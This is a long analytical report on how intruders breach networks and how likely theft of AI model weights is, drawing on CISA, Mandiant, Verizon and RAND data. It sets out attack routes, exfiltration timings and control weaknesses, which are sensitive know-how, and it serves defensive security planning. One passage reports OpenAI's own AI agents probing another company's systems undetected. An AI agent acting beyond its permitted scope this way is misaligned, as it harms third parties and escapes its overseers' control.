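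The other large source is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* by Verizon, a US telecoms company, which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including security firms, police forces and insurers. Verizon defines a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Its percentages for initial access exclude breaches that resulted from employees' mistakes or misuse of their access, which leaves about 20,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025.

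| Source | What the percentages count | Exploited flaws | Credentials | Phishing and similar deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments, 2022 | Recorded successes, probably several per network in some cases | 1% | 54% | 36% by email |
| Assessments, 2023 | 327 recorded successes in 143 assessments (reconstructed) | 4.89% to 9.48% | 41.28% | 37% to 42% by email |
| Mandiant, 2025 | Investigations with an identified starting point | 32% | 9% | 6% by email, 11% by voice |
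| Verizon, 2024–2025 | Breaches, by the first known step | 31% | 13% | 16% phishing, 6% "pretexting" |

Pretexting means deceiving someone in a live exchange, often by telephone, for example by posing as an employee who needs a new password.

According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials, which had been the most common starting point throughout the 19-year history of Verizon's report. The share for stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13% in a year, partly because Verizon began to count pretexting as a separate starting point. Without that change, the share would have been 16%.

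The 13% also covers only breaches in which credentials were the first known step. Credential abuse occurred at some point in 39% of the breaches, more than any other method Verizon tracked. The 39% is a better comparison for CISA's valid accounts figure, because CISA's teams may record a valid account as initial access even when they first used it inside the network. So the incident data support CISA's emphasis on credentials more strongly than the 13% alone does.

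Real intruders also use routes that an RVA hardly tests. Of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, 11% began with voice phishing, 10% with a foothold that another intruder had already established, 6% with insiders and 5% with a compromised supplier or other third party. These total 32%, the same share as exploited flaws. The standard phishing test uses email, and assessors can't realistically wait for an intruder to establish a foothold they could use.

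The two reports also have their own biases. Mandiant investigates intrusions that someone has discovered and considers serious enough to call in a specialist firm. Its most frequent clients in 2025 were technology companies, followed by financial ones, whereas CISA mainly tests government bodies and infrastructure operators. Verizon admits that its contributors change over time, which affects its results. Neither report counts failed attacks, so neither can show how likely an attack is to succeed.

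Mandiant also reports how often it observed each ATT&CK technique, which allows a closer comparison. These percentages add up to far more than 100%, so they must be rates rather than shares of a whole, and they fit a total of 412 investigations. The assessments' figures below are the highest rates that the reconstructed counts allow.

| Technique | Assessments, 2023 | Mandiant's investigations, 2025 |
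|---|---|---|
| Valid accounts, for initial access | 94% | 17.0% |
| Exploited public-facing applications | 11% to 22% | 27.7% |
| External remote services | 6% | 23.8% |
| Credential dumping | 67% | 13.6% |
| Spoofed name resolution | 61% | No entry |
| Reused password hashes | 54% | 1.0% |
| Data from shared network drives | 61% | 3.4% |
| Exfiltration over the command channel | 36% | 7.8% |

Intruders may reuse hashes and search shared drives more often than investigators record. Assessors write down what they do, while investigators have to work out what happened from whatever traces remain. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its investigations, but its rates for all the exfiltration techniques add up to only about 15%, so in most of the thefts it recorded no method for getting the data out. A reused hash may be even harder to spot because the resulting login can look normal.

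Real intruders exploited public-facing applications and used external remote services more often than the assessors did. These two rows are the useful ones because missing evidence would lower Mandiant's rates, so it can't explain why they are higher.

### Why assessors rarely exploited public-facing applications

The contrast is sharpest in 2022, when Cybersecurity Dive put these exploits at 1% of the attacks CISA studied, against Mandiant's 32%, a ratio of about thirty to one. CISA's share was unusually low that year. It was 11.8% in 2020 and at least 4.89% in 2023, and the 2023 figures reduce the ratio to between three and seven to one.

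Differences in counting account for little of what is left:

- Mandiant's 32% can include flaws in software that isn't internet-facing. However, its rate for public-facing applications alone is 27.7% of all investigations, including those whose starting point it couldn't identify.
- Valid accounts may inflate CISA's total, but without them exploited applications would still make up only about 2% of the 2022 successes.
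- The periods differ by about three years, but exploits have been the most common starting point in Mandiant's data every year since 2020.

The rules explain some of the remaining gap. Assessors have to avoid disruption, and an exploit can crash the server it is aimed at. Web application testing is also one of the methods an RVA "may" include, according to CISA's 2020 report, so some organisations may not have had it.

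Assessors probably also lack some of the intruders' best tools. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and intruders had used all three as "zero-days", meaning before the maker had released a fix. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before its fix came out in April 2025, but six more used it afterwards. An assessor could have copied those later attacks, so zero-days can't fully explain why assessments differ from real intrusions.

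If the tested organisations patched well, they must have been much better at it than average. Verizon examined how more than 13,000 organisations handled the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws found on their systems, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days. But these figures include machines that outsiders can't reach, and organisations may well patch the reachable ones first.

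The most important reason is probably that intruders can choose their victims. Suppose one organisation in 100 has a server with a particular unpatched flaw. A team that tests ten organisations has a 90% chance of finding no such server. A criminal who scans 10,000 organisations will find about 100 and can break into all of them. In a report on those 100 break-ins, exploits would account for every case, even though 99% of the organisations scanned never had the flaw.

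Something like this happened in 2025, when criminals used the Oracle flaw to steal documents from a number of organisations and then sent them extortion emails. Mandiant encountered the program they used to download further malware in 3.2% of its investigations that year, more often than any other. Campaigns like this may affect Verizon's data even more, because Verizon has expanded its bulk collection of cases from large public extortion campaigns, so a single flaw can add many breaches at once.

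Victim selection would produce a large gap even if assessors had no rules to follow and the tested organisations patched no better than others, so it seems the best single explanation. The published data can't confirm this. To do so, CISA would have to report how many teams looked for a flaw in a public-facing application, how many found one and how many decided not to use it.

An intruder who wants one particular organisation's data falls between the two. Like an assessor, this intruder can't pick the target to suit the flaw. But the intruder can spend months waiting for a new flaw in something the organisation uses, or bring a zero-day. The 1% therefore underestimates how often such an intruder would get in through an exploit, and the 32% doesn't measure that chance.

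How intruders get in also depends on where an organisation keeps its systems. Of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated, only 6% began with an exploit. Voice phishing was the most common starting point at 23%, followed by third parties at 17% and stolen credentials at 16%.

### Volt Typhoon and other state groups

In its 2023 report, CISA compares the assessors' techniques with those of groups linked to China. It uses Volt Typhoon, which has broken into US critical infrastructure, as an example for seven of the eleven steps.

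The closest match to the assessments is Volt Typhoon's intrusion at a water utility. The operators connected through a VPN with an administrator's credentials, then used the same credentials to open a remote desktop session on another machine. Over nine months they moved to several servers, obtained credentials from the domain controller and took data from a file server. An RVA team could have taken much the same steps, though not over nine months.

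Once inside a network, Volt Typhoon rarely uses malware and works mainly with programs that are already part of the system, including several that CISA's teams also used. Assessors avoid malware so that they don't damage anything, while Volt Typhoon uses built-in tools so that its activity looks like ordinary administration. It also selectively deletes log entries to hide its work, and CISA reports that it has stayed undetected in some networks for several years.

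Other comparisons are weaker. Reusing password hashes was the assessors' most common way of moving between machines, but CISA says only that Volt Typhoon "may be capable of" it after taking over the directory. Investigators have mostly observed the group using remote desktop sessions with valid administrator credentials. Volt Typhoon's entry methods also differ from the assessors'. Intruders in a related cluster of activity in late 2023 and early 2024 got in through flaws in Citrix and Ivanti products, which organisations use to give staff remote access.

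Attacks with the same label can also require very different levels of skill. In an RVA, "valid accounts" can mean that someone left a default password on an administrator's account. CISA uses the same label for the 2023 attack by Storm-0558, another Chinese group, which exploited an error in Microsoft's code to obtain a signing key, used it to forge login tokens and opened 25 email accounts, including some at the State Department.

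CISA illustrated eleven steps with examples from ten groups, and it could choose the examples after seeing the assessors' results. Because ATT&CK is based on real attacks, CISA was likely to find a match for each step, so the matches are weak evidence that the assessments resemble a typical state operation. They do show that capable groups use ordinary techniques when these are good enough. An organisation that fixes its passwords and patches its servers therefore removes easy options for state intruders as well as criminals.

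The matches don't show how often a state group would succeed. If assessors take control of the domain in a two-week test, a group like Volt Typhoon could probably do the same from a similar foothold, provided it avoided detection for long enough. It might also succeed where the assessors fail, because it has more time and may have tools they lack. Some attacks don't depend on the weaknesses an RVA looks for. Fixing every finding in an RVA report would not have kept Storm-0558 out of those email accounts, because the error was in Microsoft's code.

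## Which ways of stealing AI model weights the assessments test

CISA's assessments directly test 6 of the 38 ways of stealing model weights in the inventory used here. These include the ways most likely to work for a lone criminal with little money, but few of those open to a state. Taking over an organisation's Windows domain also doesn't necessarily give a team access to the weights, which may be on separate machines with their own accounts.

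### What a thief would copy

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until it gives good answers, which takes a lot of data and computing power. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights gets the trained model without paying to train it.

The thief still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. Running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND put the cost of running one at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The developer can't get the copy back, and can't monitor or restrict it because it runs on the thief's machines. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of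 the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

Weights are usually in several places at once. The developer keeps the files in storage, and training servers and inference servers (the machines that answer users' requests) load them into memory. Researchers also work with them, and some customers run a model on their own premises. Copies can build up in backups, in versions saved partway through training, and on the machines of researchers who meant to keep them only briefly. The security team may not know about these copies, so one of them may be easier to steal than the main one.

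### The inventory and its ratings

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sorts 38 attack vectors into nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, hard-to-obtain access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

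The inventory also has five operational capacity classes for attackers (OC1 to OC5) and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Examples of added protection at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1: multifactor authentication, basic encryption of weights |
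| OC2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys for sensitive access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3: software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year | $10 million | SL4: hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
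| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5: weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

Insiders have far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they already have access. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against them costs about the same.

For each class, RAND rates each vector from 1 to 5. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. RAND assumes the victim is an average technology company at SL1. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker needs other vectors to obtain them. The scores are therefore much higher than the chance of a complete theft. For example, if a theft takes three steps and each has a 50% chance of working once the previous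 one has worked, the whole theft has a 12.5% chance of success.

The ratings come from expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 current senior staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It asked them for estimates, showed them the tentative results and brought them together in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the published scores roughly reflect where opinion centred rather than calculated averages.

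Real incidents had a smaller role. RAND used them to help decide which vectors to list, and it disregarded an expert's claim if known cases contradicted it, such as a claim that criminals couldn't do something they had already done. RAND doesn't mention test results when it describes how it set the scores. Its examples for the credential vectors are mostly breaches and surveys, and it doesn't mention CISA's assessments in any of them. It uses another CISA document, the Zero Trust Maturity Model, to define the security levels. (Zero trust means checking every request for access, even from inside the network.) So the assessments offer a mostly independent check on the ratings, though some of the experts may well have known the results.

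The experts agreed most about ordinary digital attacks and the weaker attackers in OC1 to OC3, the same areas where CISA's data are most relevant. They disagreed much more about side-channel attacks, physical attacks and what states can do.

### Later work on the framework

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted the framework to the research ideas that make AI systems better. These are harder to protect than weights, since someone can pass on an idea in a short conversation. The paper lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories and defines its own five security levels.

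Other groups have focused on SL5, which RAND considered impossible to achieve in 2024. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data centre operators and chip makers, that is working on a standard. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, set the goal of giving US developers the option of SL5 within three years.

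Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. Its 43 controls add to an existing US government catalogue of security measures, and it aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The standard starts with buildings, hardware and staffing because developers have to plan these years ahead. An RVA tests almost none of this, so CISA's results are of little use for judging whether the standard would work.

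### What the assessments cover

The next table sorts the 38 vectors into three groups by what CISA's teams did and gives the published scores for OC2 and OC3. Exfiltration has its own row because it is a step in many thefts, not one of the 38 vectors.

| Group | Attack vector | What the assessors did | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested directly | Social engineering | Sent phishing emails to staff | 4 | 5 |
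| | Password guessing and cracking | Guessed passwords and cracked hashes | 2 | 3 |
| | Exposed credentials | Used passwords left in files and code, and intercepted login data | 3 | 4 |
| | Expanding illegitimate access | Gained higher rights and moved between machines | 3 | 5 |
| | Known flaws with a fix available | Exploited unpatched systems | 4 | 4 |
| | Incorrect configuration | Used faulty permissions and certificate settings | 2 | 3 |
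| Tested weakly | Known flaws without a full fix | May have exploited some, but CISA doesn't count them separately | 2 | 3 |
| | Flaws in access control software | Rarely exploited programming errors to gain rights | 1 | 2 |
| | Less secure copies of data | Searched shared drives, without counting duplicates | 2 | 3 |
| | Less secure ways of logging in | Used some old services they came across | 1 | 2 |
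| | Planted portable devices | Recorded two successes with devices or media in 2023 | 2 | 4 |
| | Suppliers with access to information | Recorded three successes through trusted relationships in 2023 | 1 | 2 |
| | Exfiltration (a step) | Took out small amounts of data | – | – |
| Not tested | Zero-days (2 vectors) | Tested against known threats | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| | Broken encryption, backdoors and stolen master secrets (3) | No such test | 1 | 1–2 |
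| | AI-specific attacks (5) | No such test | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| | Isolated networks, side channels and wiretaps (3) | No such test | 1 | 1–2 |
| | Other physical attacks (6) | Didn't enter buildings as part of the standard tests | 1 | 1–3 |
| | Compromised equipment, services and code (2) | Stayed within the systems they had agreed to test | 2 | 4 |
| | Human intelligence (5) | Didn't bribe, threaten or place staff | 1 | 1–4 |

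Even a direct test can be narrow. For example, phishing emails don't test how staff would respond to a convincing phone call. Known flaws count as directly tested because the teams exploited them, though they succeeded this way much less often than by logging in with real passwords.

Some placements are debatable because the two lists divide attacks differently. Spoofed name resolution fits best under exposed credentials, because RAND includes intercepting credentials on their way to a server in that category. The certificate service at the healthcare organisation could count as a faulty configuration or as a less secure way of logging in. This choice wouldn't change which vectors the teams tested directly, since they also found badly set permissions on shared drives.

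A low success count means little for vectors in the weakly tested group. These include access through suppliers, whose own networks the teams are normally not allowed to test, and exfiltration, because the teams never tried to copy terabytes of data.

RAND reports prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day. One at the low end would use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget, while an OC3 group could buy several. An RVA team's failure to find an unpatched flaw in a server is therefore much stronger evidence about an OC2 attacker's chances than about an OC3 group's.

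Side-channel attacks infer secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as its power use or the radio signals it gives off. Many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way because the data comes out too slowly. But a decryption key is far smaller than the weights, and a thief who gets one may be able to read encrypted weights copied by another route. Testing for side-channel attacks takes specialist equipment and access to the hardware, which an RVA doesn't provide.

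The experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Bribery and extortion each score 4 for OC3. An RVA team begins its second week inside the network, in something like an insider's position, but the assessment can't measure how many employees would take a bribe.

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many questions through its public interface and calculates weights from the answers, without breaking in. Researchers have recovered one part of several OpenAI models this way, but experts' views on extracting a whole model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. A related method, distillation, uses the answers to train a new model that behaves similarly. An assessment of an agency's office network doesn't test either method.

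The assessments cover a smaller share of the danger as attackers become more capable. For OC2, the inventory has two vectors with a score of at least 4, social engineering and known flaws with a fix available, and CISA's teams tested both directly. For OC3, they tested 4 of 13 such vectors. For states, they tested 4 of 18 at OC4 and 5 of 29 at OC5. RAND also says that eight vectors are likely infeasible below OC4 but feasible above it. Its table of scores contains nine such vectors, and CISA's teams tested none of them.

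An organisation that fixes every finding in an RVA report would therefore stop many OC2 attackers, but most routes would remain open to a state. RAND warns that spending heavily on defence against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in defence against another, because a thief needs only one complete route.

### One rating worked through: stolen credentials

The attack vector closest to stolen credentials is the exploitation of exposed credentials, meaning passwords and keys that users or badly designed systems leave within an attacker's reach. It scores 3 for OC2 (a 40% to 60% chance) and 4 for OC3 (a 60% to 80% chance). The inventory rates password guessing and cracking separately, one point lower for each class.

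An RVA is a reasonable comparison for OC2, because a small team working for two weeks puts in roughly as much effort as one capable person working for several weeks. In 2023, assessors succeeded 135 times in using valid accounts for initial access, so the success rate could be as high as 94%, which would be a score of 5.

But some of those successes probably came from inside the network, and the score depends on how many:

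- If a quarter of the 135 successes came from outside, the rate was about 24%, a score of 2.
- If half did, it was about 47%, a score of 3.
- If three quarters did, it was about 71%, a score of 4.

The assessments therefore fit the published 3, but they would fit a 2 or a 4 nearly as well.

The rate would probably be lower against the company RAND had in mind, for two reasons. That company uses multifactor authentication, which is part of SL1, while CISA doesn't report how many of the tested organisations did. The rating also counts only credentials that bring the attacker closer to the weights. A default password on a printer may count as a success in an RVA but be useless to a thief, just as the phished passwords at the healthcare organisation were useless to the assessors.

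So the RVA evidence is no reason to change the OC2 rating. But it makes a very low rating hard to defend for organisations without multifactor authentication, because the teams found so many weak, default and forgotten passwords using ordinary methods.

The assessments give at best a lower bound for OC3. Ten professionals with several months should do at least as well from outside as an RVA team with one week, which is consistent with scoring OC3 higher than OC2. To justify a score of 5, the assessors' own success rate from outside would have to exceed 80%, which would require at least 85% of the 135 successes to have come from outside. That seems unlikely because so many of CISA's examples involve accounts in the internal directory, so a score of 4 remains reasonable.

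The 4 is less clear for insiders. RAND describes its scores in one place as the chance that an arbitrary attacker in the class succeeds, and in another as the chance that the class's most capable member does. An employee who already has access to the weights doesn't need to steal a password, so the RVA results don't help with that case.

Newer research on AI provides a better argument for raising the scores of weak attackers. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems available in April 2026 made hacking skills much more widely available than 2025 systems did, even to people without special expertise. The 2024 scores can't reflect this change, and neither can CISA's newest published tests, which are older still.

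### Why control of the domain may not be enough

If an AI developer keeps its weights outside the Windows directory, a domain administrator's rights don't automatically extend to them. Four kinds of separation matter here, but an intruder may be able to get around each.

**Separate cloud identities.** A cloud provider keeps its own accounts and permissions, so a Windows administrator may have no rights over files stored there. But many organisations use single sign-on, in which one login gives access to many services. RAND includes single sign-on even in SL1. If the cloud service relies on the Windows directory to verify logins, an intruder who controls the directory could reset an engineer's password and log in as that engineer. Requiring a hardware security key would block this, unless the intruder could register a new key.

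Training and inference usually run on large groups of Linux servers, which don't have to belong to the Windows domain. A Windows password hash is useless on a server that accepts only its own login keys. But if the workstations of the engineers who manage the servers belong to the domain, an intruder can take one over and wait for an engineer to log in to the servers. Something similar happened at LastPass, a password manager company, where, according to RAND, attackers put a program that records typing on an employee's personal computer and used the captured password to reach sensitive material.

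**Keys held in hardware.** A developer can encrypt the weights and keep the key in a device that never releases it, so a copy of the encrypted file is useless by itself. However, a server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder who controls that server may be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing greatly reduces this risk by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the processor. In mid-2024, RAND considered it a major improvement but not yet ready for production use. RAND also worried about "break glass" accounts, which give a few people access to all the keys in an emergency. An intruder who takes over one of these accounts can use the keys without having to break the encryption.

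**Limits on outgoing data.** A cap on how fast data can leave the servers works even after an intruder has reached the weights. The cap relies on the weights being large, and RAND puts those of leading models in 2024 in the terabytes.

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, copying it takes 160,000 seconds, about 44 hours. The table gives the times for other caps, and for a version that the thief has shrunk to half a byte per weight before sending it. Shrinking the model this way makes it somewhat less accurate.

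| Cap on outgoing data | 2 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the whole connection without interruption. At 1 megabit per second, copying the full file would take longer than 122 days, the median time that espionage intruders went undetected in Mandiant's 2025 cases, but copying the shrunken version would take much less. The cap therefore gives defenders time to notice the theft, which helps only if they are watching for it.

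The experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The first view has some support where a model produces only text, because one megabit per second can carry about 20,000 words a second, assuming six bytes per word. A popular service needs more than that, and images or video need far more, so a large developer would have to raise the cap or divide its traffic among several connections. A thief who can use ten connections at once can copy the weights in a tenth of the time.

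The cap also has to be enforced in hardware, as it is at SL4, because an intruder with administrator rights could switch off a software limit. And it has to apply to every machine that holds the weights. A forgotten copy on an ordinary file server would have no cap, and an RVA team that controlled the domain could probably reach that server.

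## What success rate to expect against an AI developer

The middle estimate is that about 5% of serious attempts to steal an AI developer's weights over the network would succeed. The range is wide, from about 0.2% to 58%, mostly because the assessments barely tested two of the four steps in such a theft. The estimate starts from a base rate, which here is the success rate against the organisations that CISA and the Coast Guard tested. AI developers differ from those organisations in ways that could make the rate much higher or lower.

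### Four steps, two of them guesses

An intruder who comes in from the internet has to:

1. get into the network;
2. take control of the identity system, usually the central directory;
3. use that control to reach the weights;
4. copy the weights out before anyone acts.

If each probability assumes the earlier steps have worked, multiplying all four gives the chance of a complete theft. The last column of the table shows how that chance changes when one step's probability varies and the others stay at their middle values.

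| Step | Low | Middle | High | Total if only this step varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 45% | 55% | 90% | 4.4% to 8.8% |
| Control of the identity system | 40% | 65% | 90% | 3.3% to 7.4% |
| Access to the weights (assumed) | 10% | 30% | 80% | 1.8% to 14.3% |
| Removal before anyone acts (assumed) | 10% | 50% | 90% | 1.1% to 9.7% |
| All four steps | 0.18% | 5.4% | 58% | – |

The low value for entry is the 2019 rate for phishing links, which worked in 20 of 44 assessments (45%). The middle value comes from Coast Guard teams, which got in with phished credentials in 66% of their assessments in 2023 and, according to Coast Guard Cyber Command, 45% in 2024. Those percentages fit 12 of 18 assessments and 11 of 24, or 55% combined. The high value is a guess, because the 2019 rate is only a minimum.

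For the second step, the table uses a rough range of 40% to 90% for domain-level control in the Coast Guard's 2023 assessments. The teams cracked password hashes in 89% of assessments, which serves as a rough ceiling for that range.

Most assessments stop before the third step. CISA (2023) lists the goals of an RVA's penetration test as establishing a foothold, escalating privileges and compromising the domain. The Coast Guard's teams sometimes went further. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command reports that when they cracked a domain administrator's password in 2023, they used the account to reach critical business systems and the computers that control equipment. So if an organisation manages its most valuable systems through the same directory as its office computers, the third step may take almost no extra work.

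CISA's red teams tried to get into sensitive business systems in at least two of the published exercises and succeeded once. One success in two attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for the underlying success rate. The 10% and 80% in the table therefore rest on assumptions about how well a developer has separated its weights from its other systems.

The fourth step is just as uncertain, because no assessor tried to copy anything as large as a leading model's weights out of a network. The low value is for a developer that limits outgoing traffic in hardware and has people monitoring it day and night. The high value is for one where a two-day transfer would look like an ordinary backup.

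The last two steps can together change the total by a factor of 72, compared with 4.5 for the first two, so better data on phishing would hardly narrow the estimate.

A developer could narrow it by storing a dummy file as large as the real weights, under the same controls, and asking a red team to steal it. Even a few attempts would help. A team that had already reached the file would fail three times in a row 0.1% of the time if it had a 90% chance of getting the file out on each attempt, and 73% of the time if it had a 10% chance.

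### What the multiplication leaves out

The figures for the first two steps only partly describe the same organisations. The low value for entry covers organisations that CISA tested in 2019, while the figure for the second step comes from 18 organisations in or around ports and shipping, tested about four years later. The middle value for entry is a closer match, because it covers those 18 assessments and 24 more from the same sector in 2024. None of these groups was a sample of technology companies.

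The Coast Guard's figures for the second step also include networks that nobody had broken into. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *2022 Cyber Trends and Insights in the Marine Environment* (2023) notes that its teams "either gained or were given initial access", and the internal tests in 2024 began with an ordinary user's access. The figures can be used for the second step because they measure what happens once someone is inside. But organisations that can be broken into probably also have weaker internal security than average, so the second step may succeed more often against them.

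All the steps in the chain depend on each other in the same way. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 20% chance of failing at each of the four steps, and half are careless, with an 80% chance. The average is 50% per step, and multiplying the four averages gives 6.3%. But the chance of failing at all four is 0.16% for a careful developer and 41% for a careless one, which average 20.6%. Multiplying the averages understates the average risk by a factor of more than three, and the result is far from the true figure for either kind of developer.

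Repeated attempts also raise the overall chance of success. At 5.4% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have a 42% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a defence that stops the first will often stop the next nine, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. If 5.4% of developers had a gap that always worked and the rest had none, the chance would still be 5.4% after ten attempts. A persistent attacker's chance is probably between 5.4% and 42%, since staff, software and known flaws change from month to month.

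The chain covers only one family of attacks. An employee who can already read the weights doesn't need the first three steps, and someone who steals a backup from a supplier may not need the developer's identity system. The chance that somebody steals the weights by any means is therefore higher than the estimate from the chain.

### Why developers may be harder targets

The most important difference between the assessed organisations and an AI developer may be how people log in. About 37% of the organisations in the Coast Guard's 2024 assessments used multi-factor authentication (MFA), and the teams got past it in roughly half of those cases. So about four in five had no MFA or had a form that failed. In 2023 the weak forms were codes sent by text message or voice call, and phone prompts that users could approve without matching a number. In 2024 the teams also sent users repeated prompts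 until someone approved one, or stole the record that keeps a browser logged in.

If an AI developer requires hardware security keys for every login from outside, an intruder can't use a phished password in most cases, even by getting an employee to approve a login prompt. The keys wouldn't stop an intruder who stole an open session from an employee's computer. The 45% to 66% success rates for entry come mostly from organisations without such keys, so they could be far too high for this developer.

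Multi-party approval acts on the third step by requiring a second person to agree before any account can read or copy the weights. An intruder who controls the identity system might still pose as both people, so the approvals have to depend on something that system can't reset, such as a hardware key that each person holds.

Developers can also afford specialists. In 2024, 73% of the organisations that worked with the Coast Guard's teams paid an outside firm to manage at least part of their security. A large AI company can instead have its own staff watch the systems that hold its weights and learn what normal traffic there looks like. This is easier than watching a whole office network, because few accounts should ever touch the weights.

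Suppose these measures reduce an intruder's chance of getting in to 15%, of taking control of the identity system to 40%, and of completing each of the last two steps to 10%. The chance of a complete theft is then 0.06%, or about one in 1,700 attempts. That figure holds only if an intruder can't defeat several of the controls at once.

Some developers say they have such controls. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. It aimed these protections mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. These are the right kinds of control for the last two steps, but an announcement is weaker evidence than a test because a company can be wrong about whether its controls work, as many of the Coast Guard's partners were about their network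 segmentation.

An outside audit would be better evidence if it tested whether the controls could be bypassed. Confirming that a company has a written policy of two-person approval doesn't show that the policy covers every copy of the weights. A useful audit would report how many copies the auditor found, which accounts could reach them, and whether a large test transfer set off an alarm.

### Why they may be easier or more exposed

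Phishing is easier against a company with more staff. In the Coast Guard's 2023 assessments, 10.8% of phishing emails led to a click, and 6.7% of the people who clicked entered their credentials, so about 0.7% of emails produced a password, roughly a tenth of the 2022 rate. At the 2023 rate, emailing 100 people has a 52% chance of producing at least one password, and emailing 1,000 people is almost certain to produce one. Fast growth probably makes this worse, because new employees don't yet know which requests are normal, and a company may add accounts and systems faster than its security staff can review them.

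Security keys would make most of those passwords useless, but an intruder may not need a password. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how, in late July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron got into the accounts of OpenAI users, including some employees. They began with a flaw in Discourse, third-party software that OpenAI used for its community forum. People could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and the researchers used this connection to reach accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

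The operation took less than three days. According to InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026), the researchers spent under $3,000 on AI models, and the second flaw was in OpenAI's single sign-on. OpenAI thanked the researchers, fixed the flaws and paid them $6,500, which is good evidence that the break-in was real. The payment covered only the sign-on flaw because the forum software was outside the scope of OpenAI's reward programme, though attackers can also exploit flaws in out-of-scope software.

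Only the researchers' own statements support other parts of the story, including their claim that they could have reached apps connected to the accounts, such as email and Slack, a workplace messaging service. That would have been a serious breach, since engineers may discuss passwords, system designs and security problems there. But neither report describes any access to model weights. The case is therefore evidence about entry and perhaps part of the second step, but not about the last two steps.

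It is also only one case, and Hacktron's researchers are experienced. According to CBS News, they had previously hacked Apple, Google and Microsoft Teams, among others. The case shows that a small team with little money could get into staff accounts at a leading developer, but not how often such attempts work, because people who look for rewards try many targets and publish their successes.

OpenAI closed the hole within 14 hours, according to InfoCity. That is fast, but the researchers had told OpenAI about the hole, so the figure measures repair, not detection. The evidence on detection is less encouraging. OpenAI has conceded that it should have reacted sooner to "some early signals" from its own AI agents, which began probing another company's systems in May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Missing small amounts of outgoing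 traffic from test systems isn't the same as missing terabytes from the servers that hold the weights, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI company notices everything its machines send out.

Developers also attract more capable attackers than most ports or local governments do. A state that wants a particular model can spend months attacking one company, and a better defence may only offset that extra effort.

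Pessimistic values of 80%, 80%, 60% and 80% for the four steps give a 31% chance of a complete theft. But Hacktron's break-in supports a high value only for entry. If entry is 80% and the later steps keep the careful developer's low values from above, the chance is 0.32%, or about one in 300. The risk of theft can be low even when entry is easy, provided the later controls work, so their effectiveness matters more than how many employees fall for a phishing email.

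### How AI changes who can attack

AI systems can now do much of what the assessors did in their internal week, at least on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulation called "The Last Ones", which it describes as a 32-step attack across several machines and parts of a corporate network. Human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

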